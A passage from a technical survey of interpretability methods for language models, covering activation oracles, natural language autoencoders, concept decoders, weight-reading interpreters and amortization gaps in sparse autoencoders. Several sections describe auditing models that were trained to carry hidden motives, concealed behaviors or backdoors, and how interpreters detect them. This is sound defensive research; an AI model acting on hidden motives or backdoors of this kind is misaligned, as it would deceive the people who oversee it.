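Researchers can mostly reuse the procedure on a new model, but most findings from earlier models won't apply to it. Google DeepMind trained one suite of SAEs, Gemma Scope, for its Gemma 2 models and had to build another, Gemma Scope 2, for Gemma 3. Neurons are already part of the network and need no separate training, but they still need new descriptions for each model because neuron 2,760 in one model is unrelated to neuron 2,760 in another.

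Hypotheses from one model can apply to another even when the measurements behind them do not. The six groups of neurons that Arora and colleagues found for the Dallas question matched categories that Anthropic's researchers had found earlier by using transcoders on a different model. Knowing what to look for surely made the groups easier to find, which saves work but also makes people more likely to see a pattern they expect.

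Fine-tuned copies of a network are the easiest case. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model and found that fine-tuning largely reuses what the neurons already did. Many descriptions of the base model's neurons therefore remain useful, and the analyst can concentrate on what changed. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had trained into the models and hidden.

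Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether one can tell that two separately trained networks solve a task in the same way without first working out what that way is. If so, an explanation of a small model could be used for a large one. They first make variants of each model by altering parts that play no role in the task, so each variant still works the same way as its parent. They then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, allowing for any linear transformation between them. If the two models work alike, both results should be equally likely, and the *congruity* score is near 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

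They first tested this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers for each algorithm. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different algorithms averaged 0.43 if both algorithms sorted the list, but only 0.01 if one sorted and the other counted.

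They then compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on a task in which the model must complete "John gave the drink to" with the name of the other person in the story. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This suggests that an explanation of how Pythia-160M does the task could also apply to Pythia-2.8B, which is more than fifteen times larger.

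The saving is smaller than it looks because the circuit search must still be repeated for each model. To make the variants, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts of each model were irrelevant, and they took this from circuits that others had already found in both families. Only the human work of describing what the circuit does carries over. The language-model test also covered just one simple task and models with fewer than 3 billion weights, and two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models for reasons Sun and Toneva could not determine.

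The explanation that carries over is also not necessarily the only one. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can fit several algorithms and several circuits can fit the same one. Two careful teams could therefore analyse the same network and reach different explanations that both pass the usual tests.

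## How do learned interpreters work, and what do they amortize over?

A circuit analyst can propose an explanation and then test it, but training an interpreter usually requires the right answers in advance, often for hundreds of thousands of examples, even though a network may have no single right explanation. Interpreters differ mainly in where those answers come from. Some developers hide an instruction in the prompt and ask the interpreter about it, while others use the text around the activation. Natural language autoencoders need no labels for most of their training, only a second model that can rebuild the activation from its description. For interpreters that read weights, researchers usually plant a property in a network and train the interpreter to name it.

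### Asking questions about an activation

Most interpreters of activations are language models, usually fine-tuned copies of the target. A language model converts each input token into a vector, its *embedding*, before the first layer. A researcher can therefore put a placeholder token in the interpreter's prompt and overwrite its embedding with an activation from the target. Two early methods, SelfIE and Patchscopes, did roughly this with a copy that had not been fine-tuned. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) call such methods brittle because activations from the middle of a network look quite different from embeddings. They fine-tuned the copy, which they call the decoder, to handle the difference.

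Each training example used by Pan and colleagues combines a *stimulus*, which is an ordinary request such as asking what color the sky is, with a *control*, which is an instruction placed before it, such as to imagine being a pirate. Without a control, most prompts produce replies too bland to ask questions about. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the controls, expanded them into dialogues, and wrote questions and answers about the assistant's behavior, such as a question about how it will speak, with the answer "like a pirate". Pan and colleagues then ran the target model, Llama 3 8B, on the prompts and recorded its activations at layer 15. They inserted the activations at the decoder's input, followed by the question, and trained the decoder to give the answer.

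In this setup, the decoder could learn to pick out the word "pirate" without learning how the target represents a persona, because activations at the control's own tokens still contain traces of those tokens' embeddings. For part of the data, Pan and colleagues therefore withheld these activations and supplied only those at the stimulus, so the decoder had to use what the target's attention heads had copied forward from the control.

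In one test, a hidden instruction told the target to play one of 25 scientists. The decoder saw only activations from the user's messages, while GPT-4 read the whole dialogue, including the target's replies. The decoder's accuracy in identifying the scientist was 18.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4's. In one dialogue, the target was playing Claude Shannon and hinted at being a codebreaker, which fits Alan Turing equally well, so only the activations could distinguish the two.

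### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted an interpreter that could answer questions very unlike those in its training. Their oracle's prompt gives the layer the activations came from, then one placeholder per activation, then the question. After the oracle's second layer, they add each target activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

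$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The double bars denote a vector's length. Suppose $h_i$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v_i$ is (0, 20). The formula shrinks $v_i$ to length 1, stretches it to length 5, and adds it to $h_i$, which gives (3, 9). A $v_i$ of (0, 2000) would give the same result. This lets one oracle accept vectors from different layers, or differences between vectors, without tuning their scale. But the oracle receives only an activation's direction, not its length, so it has no direct way to tell a strong activation from a weak one.

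Karvonen and colleagues trained on three kinds of data:

- The LatentQA questions about hidden instructions.
- Seven existing classification datasets, which they rewrote as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive.
- *Context prediction*, in which the oracle receives activations from 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them.

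Context-prediction data can be expanded without limit because the labels come from the text itself. The oracle trained on all three kinds of data did best in ten of twelve combinations of target model and test. Karvonen and colleagues trained a separate oracle for each of four target models, on about a million examples, and applied each oracle to its target model and to fine-tuned copies of that model without further training.

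Context prediction has an obvious weakness. An oracle that gets good at recovering the surrounding text can answer many questions from the recovered text alone, as any reader of the prompt could. Researchers call this *text inversion*. It makes an oracle look informative when the activation has served only as a compressed copy of the prompt. In June 2026, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce this problem along with two others, vague answers and invented ones. They changed four things:

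1. They replaced the LatentQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, and cut it in two. It then wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the activations there.
2. For context prediction, they used text that the target model had written itself instead of web pages.
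3. They supplied activations from five adjacent layers, starting at about 60% of the network's depth, instead of from one layer.
4. They doubled the strength of the injected vector, which would turn (3, 9) into (3, 14) in the example above.

On AObench, Bauer and colleagues' own benchmark, where zero means chance, the original recipe scored 0.244. The new questions alone raised this to 0.310, and the new text alone to 0.274. All four changes together raised it to 0.435. But Bauer and colleagues call the gain in capability marginal and say the oracle mainly became more pleasant to use, because it followed instructions better and gave more specific answers. The benchmark targets the faults they set out to fix, so the rise in score probably overstates the general improvement.

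Their criticism of the LatentQA questions applies to any dataset of this kind. If the activation does not contain the answer, the oracle still has to produce one. The training loss is the same as in neural posterior estimation, so an ideal oracle would answer from its prior, spreading probability over the usual answers to such questions. A user who samples one answer sees a specific claim that may be false. The new questions should reduce this problem, but only as far as Sonnet can judge what another model's activations contain.

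### A readable stage in the middle

An oracle's answer gives no sign of which part of the activation it rests on. Predictive Concept Decoders, by Huang and colleagues, address this by forcing all the information through a short list of concepts. An encoder compares the activation a with 32,768 learned directions, sets all but the k largest scores to zero, and builds a new vector from the rest:

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

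They used k = 16. The decoder, also a copy of the target with a small trained add-on, receives a′ and a question. It has no access to a, so an auditor can trace every answer to at most 16 concepts per token. The encoder runs without the question, which pushes it to keep information that is useful for many questions.

The formula is much like that of a sparse autoencoder, but the training target is text instead of the activation itself. Huang and colleagues cut web text into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens. The target model reads the first two, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder has to predict the third:

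$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p_{\text{dec}}\big(s_t \mid s_{<t},\, a'_{1:16}\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the t-th token of the third piece. The label is the actual next token in the web page. Training to match the target's own predictions instead gave slightly worse results. At this stage, then, training rewards extracting anything from the activations that helps predict text, whether or not the target uses it. The researchers then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder on questions about what the target had assumed about a user, such as marital status. The labels for these questions came from dialogues in which the target's answers to several questions were consistent with one another.

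Without an extra loss term, nearly a third of the dictionary's concepts had stopped appearing in any token's top 16 after 72 million tokens. Adding a term that nudges inactive concepts towards current activations kept over 90% of the dictionary in use.

Huang and colleagues held questions about users' gender and age out of the fine-tuning. Once the encoder had trained on 36 million tokens, the decoder answered these questions about as well as a LatentQA decoder that could read the whole activation. When they replaced the encoder with an ordinary SAE, the decoder performed poorly, so it matters that the two parts learn together. The concepts' interpretability scores levelled off at around 100 million tokens, and SAEs that allowed 50 active features overtook them.

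One of their examples shows that a concept can help the decoder and still mislead a reader. A hidden instruction implied that the user was male. The relevant concepts included one labelled as the token "Jeff" and one labelled as the name "Luis". Both are reasonable evidence for "male", but someone who read only the labels would look for two people with those names.

### Rebuilding the activation from words

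Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for questions and labelled answers in the main part of their training. Their system has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target. The *activation verbalizer* (AV) takes an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The *activation reconstructor* (AR) reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training minimizes the squared error between the two:

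$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\|h - AR(z)\|^2\right]$$

They report quality as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which compares this error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Suppose always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.8. A loss of 0.52 then gives an FVE of 0.35, a loss of 0.24 gives 0.70, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first rescale every activation to length 1, so this system, too, discards the activation's original strength.

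Training has to begin with supervision because an untrained copy of the target writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut text snippets at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features a language model would probably be using to predict what comes next. They trained the AV to produce these summaries from the activations, and the AR to produce the activations from the summaries. This stage usually gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. It also trains the AV on Opus 4.5's guesses about the target's features, which they acknowledge introduces biases they have not studied.

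Reinforcement learning does the rest. A gradient cannot pass from the AR back through a string of words, so the AV learns by trial and error:

1. Draw a batch of activations and have the AV sample descriptions of each.
2. Have the AR rebuild the activation from each description, and reward the description according to how small the error is.
3. Adjust the AV to make the better-rewarded descriptions more likely.
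4. In parallel, adjust the AR by ordinary regression, so that it rebuilds the activations better from these same descriptions.

FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes several times more steps than the last. The finished systems reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. The AV and AR could develop a private code, or the AV could copy out the prompt. In early experiments without the supervised start, the descriptions in some runs became garbled while FVE went up. The supervised start prevents this, with help from a KL penalty, which in this kind of training usually limits how far a model drifts from an earlier version of itself. Many training prompts are longer than the description is allowed to be, so the AV can't copy them in full, but some descriptions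 do quote the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would probably produce a private code.

The objective is close to a standard one in statistics. The quality measure F from variational inference, which Wu and colleagues used to compare levels of amortization, can also take this form:

$$F(h,q) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log p(h\mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

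If reconstruction errors follow a bell curve, the first term is the negative squared error, up to scale, and the second is a penalty for unusual descriptions. The AV acts as the amortized posterior q, although the match is loose because the penalty in an NLA probably does not refer to a fixed prior. In the thrown-ball example, a physics program fixed what "45 degrees" meant, but in an NLA the AR takes the place of that program and changes during training to suit whatever the AV writes. A high FVE therefore shows that the description carries information about the activation, but not that each sentence in it is true in the ordinary sense.

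The AR also allows an experiment that oracles do not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation partway through a couplet and changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese". The AR converted both versions into vectors, and adding the difference to Claude's activation changed the rhyme in about half of the attempts.

Each NLA reads a single layer of one target model, and the choice of layer can determine what it finds. In a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive, an NLA placed just before the midpoint mentioned the motive. NLAs at two-thirds depth did not, but they mentioned specific behaviors that followed from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but they did not examine this closely.

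Bauer and colleagues expect NLAs to become the best starting point for training oracles, but the evidence so far is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned their verbalizers to answer questions and got better results than with no preparation, but a method that needs less compute and only reproduces the preceding tokens was often just as good. More reinforcement learning did not reliably improve the results.

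### One decoder for several models

Each system above reads the model it was copied from. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (UAV) instead uses a decoder unrelated to the target model, which the paper calls the donor. A trained *adapter* translates an activation from the target into a series of vectors that the decoder can process as if they were words. Each layer of each target needs its own adapter.

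The first stage of training keeps the decoder fixed and trains the adapter to translate a single activation so that the decoder can reproduce the text the target had processed up to that point. The second stage trains the adapter and a small add-on to the decoder together to answer questions about that text, such as what a person's profession is or what the passage is about. In *adapter-only transfer*, the researchers freeze the add-on they trained for one target and train only a new adapter for the next.

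The word "universal" therefore needs qualification. With full training, every target gets its own adapter and add-on, and the only shared part is an off-the-shelf language model that had not been trained to read activations. Adapter-only transfer reuses an add-on that has learned to read activations, but only from a single target. The doubly amortized function of Wu and colleagues could take a sample from a new model and work immediately, whereas UAV has to train again.

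The main comparison covers three tasks. BERTScore, which can fall below zero, measures how close an answer is in meaning to the reference answer, and ROUGE-L measures how much wording the two share.

| Target model | Interpreter | Classification | Facts | Gist | Overall BERTScore | Overall ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | UAV, Qwen3-4B decoder, full training | 0.315 | 0.374 | 0.323 | 0.344 | 0.254 |
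| Qwen3-4B | UAV, Qwen3-4B decoder, add-on from Llama | 0.323 | 0.372 | 0.326 | 0.347 | 0.260 |
| Qwen3-4B | Activation oracle | 0.319 | 0.158 | 0.270 | 0.234 | 0.198 |
| Qwen3-4B | LatentQA | 0.308 | 0.349 | 0.309 | 0.327 | 0.235 |
| Qwen3-4B | SelfIE (untrained) | −0.064 | −0.343 | −0.087 | −0.199 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3-4B | Patchscopes (untrained) | −0.047 | −0.340 | −0.077 | −0.190 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UAV, Llama decoder, full training | 0.356 | 0.421 | 0.317 | 0.379 | 0.286 |
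| Llama 3.1 8B | UAV, Qwen3-4B decoder, full training | 0.353 | 0.402 | 0.319 | 0.369 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UAV, Qwen3-4B decoder, add-on from Qwen | 0.321 | 0.381 | 0.308 | 0.346 | 0.257 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Activation oracle | 0.344 | 0.397 | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LatentQA | 0.348 | 0.408 | 0.317 | 0.370 | 0.285 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SelfIE (untrained) | −0.006 | −0.285 | −0.005 | −0.136 | 0.066 |
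| Llama 3.1 8B | Patchscopes (untrained) | 0.016 | −0.322 | −0.009 | −0.147 | 0.071 |

The clearest result is that training matters, since both untrained methods fail, especially on facts. The trained systems mostly perform similarly, except that the activation oracle for Qwen did very poorly on facts. An oracle of the same design nearly matched the others on Llama, so the problem is probably with the Qwen oracle rather than the design. For Llama, an unrelated decoder with half as many weights did almost as well as Llama's own.

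A bigger decoder helps. With Llama as the target, the overall BERTScore rose from 0.323 with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen decoder to 0.388 with a 14-billion-parameter one, although the 4- and 8-billion versions scored the same. A 4-billion-parameter decoder, retrained for each target, scored between 0.354 and 0.377 on four targets of up to 34 billion parameters from three model families.

In the published comparison, "layer 0" for UAV and "layer 1" for the oracle and LatentQA almost certainly refer to the decoder layer that receives the activation, rather than the layer it came from. Layers that early would be odd places to look for a model's conclusions. The paper also repeats the scores for Llama with the Qwen decoder elsewhere and gives their source as layer 27 of Llama's 32. In a separate test of six layers of Qwen3-4B, the middle-to-late ones worked best.

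Even so, the scores provide little information about what the target computes. The passages are at most 64 tokens long, and anyone who read one could answer the questions about it from its text. The test therefore measures how much of the input can still be recovered late in the network, not plans, hidden motives or intermediate steps of reasoning. The fine-tuned decoder can also answer some questions without the activation. With the adapter's output removed, it still did much better at classification than an untrained decoder, presumably because it had learned which answers are common. Its answers about facts and gist did depend on the adapter.

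### Reading weights

An interpreter of weights trains on whole networks, and whoever made each network supplies its label. The cleanest labels come from Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) uses Tracr to generate pairs of weights and programs, then trains a model to translate the weights back into code. The program describes such a network completely and exactly, unlike labels such as a fine-tuning topic or a planted defect. But these networks weren't trained on data, and networks that were may look nothing like them.

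In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) took a small pretrained image classifier, reset about a third of its 1.2 million weights, and retrained it to pick out one kind of object from the thousand in ImageNet, a standard image collection. Atkinson repeated this 60,000 times with randomly chosen objects and trained a transformer to name the object from the retrained weights. At first, the correct object was among the transformer's top ten guesses only 47% of the time. Reordering neurons leaves a network's function unchanged, so Atkinson added up to 400 reordered copies of each network to the training set, after which the transformer's first guess was right 71.3% of the time.

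In a further test, Atkinson reordered neurons without moving their connections to match, which should destroy a network's behavior. The interpreter still named the original object far more often than chance, though less often than before. So it relied partly on patterns in the weights that don't reliably indicate what the network does.

Kabra and colleagues found a similar shortcut in their weight oracle, a language model with 3 billion weights. Each row of a target's weight matrix, 8 or 16 numbers, becomes one input token, tagged with the matrix it belongs to. Before asking the oracle about defects, they tried to teach it to calculate the target's output from the target's weights. On one MLP block, its accuracy stalled at 45%. The block adds its result to its input, and a guess from the input alone was right 45.1% of the time, so the oracle had learned to ignore the weights. It succeeded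 only when they had it do one matrix multiplication at a time and left the remaining steps to ordinary code, which raised accuracy to 99% on new networks.

For the diagnostic version, the researchers planted ten kinds of defect and trained the oracle on 17 fixed questions, such as whether the network has dead neurons. On the later task of spotting backdoors, the model that could already simulate a network scored 0.73, against 0.81 for an oracle that started fresh (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Being able to run a network step by step apparently doesn't help much in recognizing what is unusual about it.

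Diff Interpretation Tuning, in which a model describes how fine-tuning changed it, covered even fewer questions. Goel and colleagues trained each interpreter on one fixed question, so they amortized its training over networks but not over questions.

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do some of this with no special training. As Ahmed recounts, Astra named the game that a small network had learned to play. It could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, but it could after looking at their attention patterns. In the same report, an edit to 0.016% of a small Qwen model's weights raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. This is weaker evidence that Astra can read weights because, as *Computation, not weight access* (2026) points out, Astra used code and repeated evaluation to edit larger language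 models, whereas it read the small networks from raw weights.

In Ahmed's own tests, Claude Opus 5.5 took class names from its memory of CIFAR-10, but also read some things correctly from the weights. It worked out from a few stored statistics that one network had stopped training after about three updates. But Ahmed found no sign that it traces the computation from input to output. Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 on the 42 tasks of *WeightBench*, which also cover repairing and writing networks. Current models could read small networks and write working controllers, but could not repair language models or distinguish an impossible edit from a difficult one.

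Presenting weights as plain text also uses many tokens. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Claude, measured about 1.45 characters per token, so a weight such as −0.123 takes about five tokens with its separator. Kabra and colleagues fit at least eight weights into one token, about forty times as dense. Writing the weights as whole numbers cuts the token count by only 43%.

### Where each design belongs

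The table groups these designs, and the Shapley-value predictors described earlier, by the three levels of reuse. Every activation interpreter in the table learned from one target at a time, even if users later apply it to fine-tuned copies. The interpreters trained on many networks all take weights as input, and those networks were tiny, compiled from programs, or variants of a single parent. None of the purpose-built interpreters learned from a varied collection of full-size language models, which the widest level would require for frontier systems.

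| Design | Input → output | Source of the right answers | Target models seen in training | Level of reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-value predictor | Text → importance scores | A slower calculation of the same scores | One | Inputs |
| LatentQA | Activations, question → answer | Instructions placed in the prompt | One | Activations |
| Activation oracle | Activations, question → answer | Instructions, labelled texts, neighboring tokens | One | Activations |
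| Predictive Concept Decoder | Activations, question → concepts, answer | Following text, then the target's assumptions about users | One | Activations |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activation → description | Model-written summaries, then the activation itself | One, at one layer | Activations |
| UAV, full training | Activation, question → answer | The text the target read | One for each adapter and add-on | Activations |
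| UAV, adapter-only transfer | Activation, question → answer | The text the target read | One for the add-on, another for the new adapter | Models, after more training |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | Weight change, question → answer | The topic chosen for fine-tuning | Thousands of copies of one base model | Models |
| Tracr decompiler | Weights → program | The program that was compiled | Many compiled transformers | Models |
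| Atkinson's interpreter | Weights → object class | The class chosen for retraining | 60,000 variants of one image classifier | Models |
| Weight oracle | Weights, question → short answer | Planted defects | About 4,400 tiny transformers | Models |
| General-purpose language model | Weights as text, question → answer | None for this task | None for this task | Models |

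## How much accuracy is lost by reusing one interpreter?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance in its target's activations unexplained. Perhaps no description of the permitted length could do better, or perhaps a better one exists and the verbalizer, which uses the same weights for every activation, failed to write it. Searching for a new description of each activation would help only in the second case. Statisticians have a standard way to separate these two losses.

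### Two gaps and their remedies

The derivation starts from F, the quality measure of variational inference. The joint probability p(x, θ) equals p(θ|x) p(x), so

$$F(x,q)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\left[\log\frac{p(\theta\mid x)\,p(x)}{q(\theta)}\right]=\log p(x)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is never negative, so log p(x) is a ceiling that F reaches only when q is the true posterior. Let q* be the best answer of the allowed form for this particular x, such as the best-fitting bell curve, and let $q_\phi$ be the answer from the shared network. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, add and subtract F(x, q*):

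$$\log p(x)-F(x,q_\phi)=\underbrace{\log p(x)-F(x,q^*)}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{F(x,q^*)-F(x,q_\phi)}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

The approximation gap is the error of the best answer the chosen form can express. The amortization gap is the additional error when the shared network doesn't produce that answer.

Cremer and colleagues measured both in variational autoencoders (VAEs). In a VAE, an encoder network turns an image into a distribution over a short list of hidden numbers, and a decoder turns numbers drawn from that distribution back into an image. To find q*, they optimized the distribution separately for each image instead of using the encoder's output. They estimated log p(x) with slow sampling methods. The results below are in nats (units of natural-log probability) and come from encoders that could output only an independent bell curve for each hidden number.

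| Training images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

On the digits the two losses were about equal. On the photographs, reuse cost far more than the restriction to bell curves.

A larger encoder, with 500 units per layer instead of 200, cut the amortization gap on the clothing images from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. But in a separate test with new images, a larger encoder overfitted and did clearly worse than a normal-sized one with a more flexible form of answer. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) even recommends limiting the encoder's capacity for this reason. For a fixed model of the data, the remedies work as follows:

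| Remedy | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| More training data | No effect | Shrinks the part due to overfitting |
| A larger interpreter | No effect | Usually shrinks, but can grow on new cases |
| Optimizing each case separately | No effect | Shrinks, to zero if the search finds the best answer |
| A richer form of answer | Shrinks | Can shrink or grow |

More data cannot help a network that is too simple to represent the rule it should learn. When Cremer and colleagues retrained an encoder with no hidden layers on MNIST, the amortization gap was 43.22 nats and the approximation gap was only 1.91 nats. A typical sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder about as simple as the one they tested.

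### A case with only one gap

Shapley values, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, are an easier case because the right answer is well defined. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2022), in *FastSHAP*, trained a network to output all the scores for an input in one pass. Their method needs no precomputed scores. At each training step it keeps a random subset s of the input's parts, records the target model's output v(s), and penalizes the network if the scores φ of those parts do not add up to the change in output:

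$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x,s}\Big[\big(v_x(s)-v_x(\varnothing)-\textstyle\sum_{i\in s}\phi_i(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

If the subsets have the right probabilities and the scores sum to the total change, the exact Shapley values minimize this loss. The network can output any list of numbers with that sum, so there is no approximation gap and all the error comes from amortization. (The method for simulating missing parts can add error of its own, but that affects direct estimation too.)

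Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP, an amortized method, with direct estimators on three tabular datasets about news articles, census respondents and company bankruptcies. For reference values, they ran KernelSHAP, a standard direct estimator, until it converged. KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations of the target model per prediction to get as close to these values as FastSHAP did in one pass, and the most efficient direct method needed 200 to 500. With more evaluations than that, direct estimation is more accurate, because its error keeps falling while FastSHAP's stays the same. FastSHAP therefore gives better scores when someone can run only 50 evaluations per prediction, but direct estimation is better for getting precise scores for one important prediction.

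### Why one layer picks the wrong vectors

An SAE's answer is a sum of dictionary vectors, and its encoder computes all their strengths $f_k$ in one step. *Sparse coding*, the older per-input method, instead searches for the best strengths for each activation x:

$$\min_{f\ge 0}\;\tfrac12\Big\|x-\sum_k f_k d_k\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_k f_k$$

The second term favors codes that use few vectors. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as an amortized approximation to this search.

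A small example shows what the approximation can miss. Take the dictionary vectors d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose each activation is a positive multiple of one of them. The encoder unit for d₃ computes max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). Its output should be positive for every multiple of d₃ and zero for every multiple of d₁ or d₂.

If the unit is silent on s·d₁ for every positive s, then w₁s + b ≤ 0 for every positive s. Taking s very small gives b ≤ 0, and taking s very large gives w₁ ≤ 0. The same argument for d₂ gives w₂ ≤ 0. Since d₃ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, the unit computes max(0, s(0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂) + b) on s·d₃. None of these terms can be positive, so the unit never fires on any positive multiple of d₃.

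In practice, training would find a compromise that suits common inputs. With w = (3, 4) and b = −4, the unit is exact for vectors of size 1 and wrong at other sizes:

| Activation | What it contains | Output of the d₃ unit | Correct strength of d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | d₁, size 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | d₂, size 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | d₃, size 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | d₂, size 2 | 4 | 0 |
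| (0.3, 0.4) | d₃, size 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A search over one-vector codes gets every row right. For (0, 2), the dot products with the three vectors are 0, 2 and 1.6, so the search picks d₂ with strength 2, which leaves no remainder. For (0.3, 0.4), the dot products are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so it picks d₃ with strength 0.5.

The search succeeds because it compares the candidates, whereas a one-layer encoder computes each strength separately. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) connects this with *explaining away*. Wet grass suggests that it rained or that a sprinkler was on. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, although the grass is just as wet. The paper proves that when features are either on or off and the activation is noisy, no one-layer encoder can give the exact probability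 that a feature is on if its vector partly overlaps another's.

Adding a second layer to the encoder solves the example. Let h₁ = max(0, x₁/0.6) and h₂ = max(0, x₁/0.6 − x₂/0.8), and let the unit for d₃ output max(0, h₁ − h₂). On s·d₃, h₁ is s and h₂ is 0, so the output is s. On multiples of d₁, h₁ and h₂ are equal, and on multiples of d₂ both are 0, so the output is 0 in both cases. The deeper encoder is still amortized, so the failure comes from the original encoder's simplicity rather than from reuse itself.

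### Starting with the encoder, finishing with a search

*Semi-amortized inference* uses the encoder's answer as the starting point for a short search on each input. For an SAE, each step of the search adjusts the code f to reduce the sparse-coding objective:

$$f \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; f-\alpha\big(D^\top(Df-x)+\lambda\mathbf{1}\big)\Big)$$

The columns of D are the dictionary vectors, and α is the step size. The term D⊤(Df − x) corrects the reconstruction, and λ pushes every strength towards zero.

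Suppose the encoder in the example leaves out d₃ and describes (0.6, 0.8) as 0.6 of d₁ plus 0.8 of d₂. The reconstruction is perfect, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty makes the objective 0.14. The best code uses d₃ alone, at a strength of 0.9 rather than 1 because of the penalty, and its objective is 0.095. The amortization gap on this input is therefore 0.045. With α = 0.5, the search adds d₃ to the code at the third step but takes roughly 100 steps to remove d₁ and d₂. A short search can therefore leave the code mostly unchanged when the encoder's code already reconstructs the activation well.

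### How large is the gap in sparse autoencoders?

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that a one-layer encoder must get some sparse codes wrong if there are more features than activation dimensions, at least two features can be active together, and a search could recover every code. The encoder's linear map cannot produce more independent dimensions than the activation has, and reading every code correctly requires as many as there are features. This is a worst-case result, so a one-layer encoder may still read most codes well if the features follow a favorable distribution. The limit does not apply to encoders with several layers.

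They then measured the loss on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. Their score is the average correlation between true and recovered feature strengths, where 1 is perfect. They separated the choice of strengths from the learning of the dictionary:

- With the true strengths as training labels, an encoder with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.
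- With the true dictionary supplied, encoders with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the one-layer encoder, and a search that started from the SAE's code scored highest.
- When the methods had to learn the dictionary too, full sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the rest. A search that used the SAE's dictionary did no better than the SAE.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained an ordinary SAE, a deeper encoder with a hidden layer, and per-input sparse coding on GPT-2 Small activations from 406 million tokens. GPT-4o wrote a description of each sampled feature, and a second copy used the description to predict which texts would activate the feature. The median score for these predictions was 0.83 for the deeper encoder and about 0.6 for the other two. The deeper encoder also reconstructed activations slightly better than the SAE. These results are good evidence for deeper encoders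 but weak evidence against per-input sparse coding, because O'Neill and colleagues had not tuned it for data of this size.

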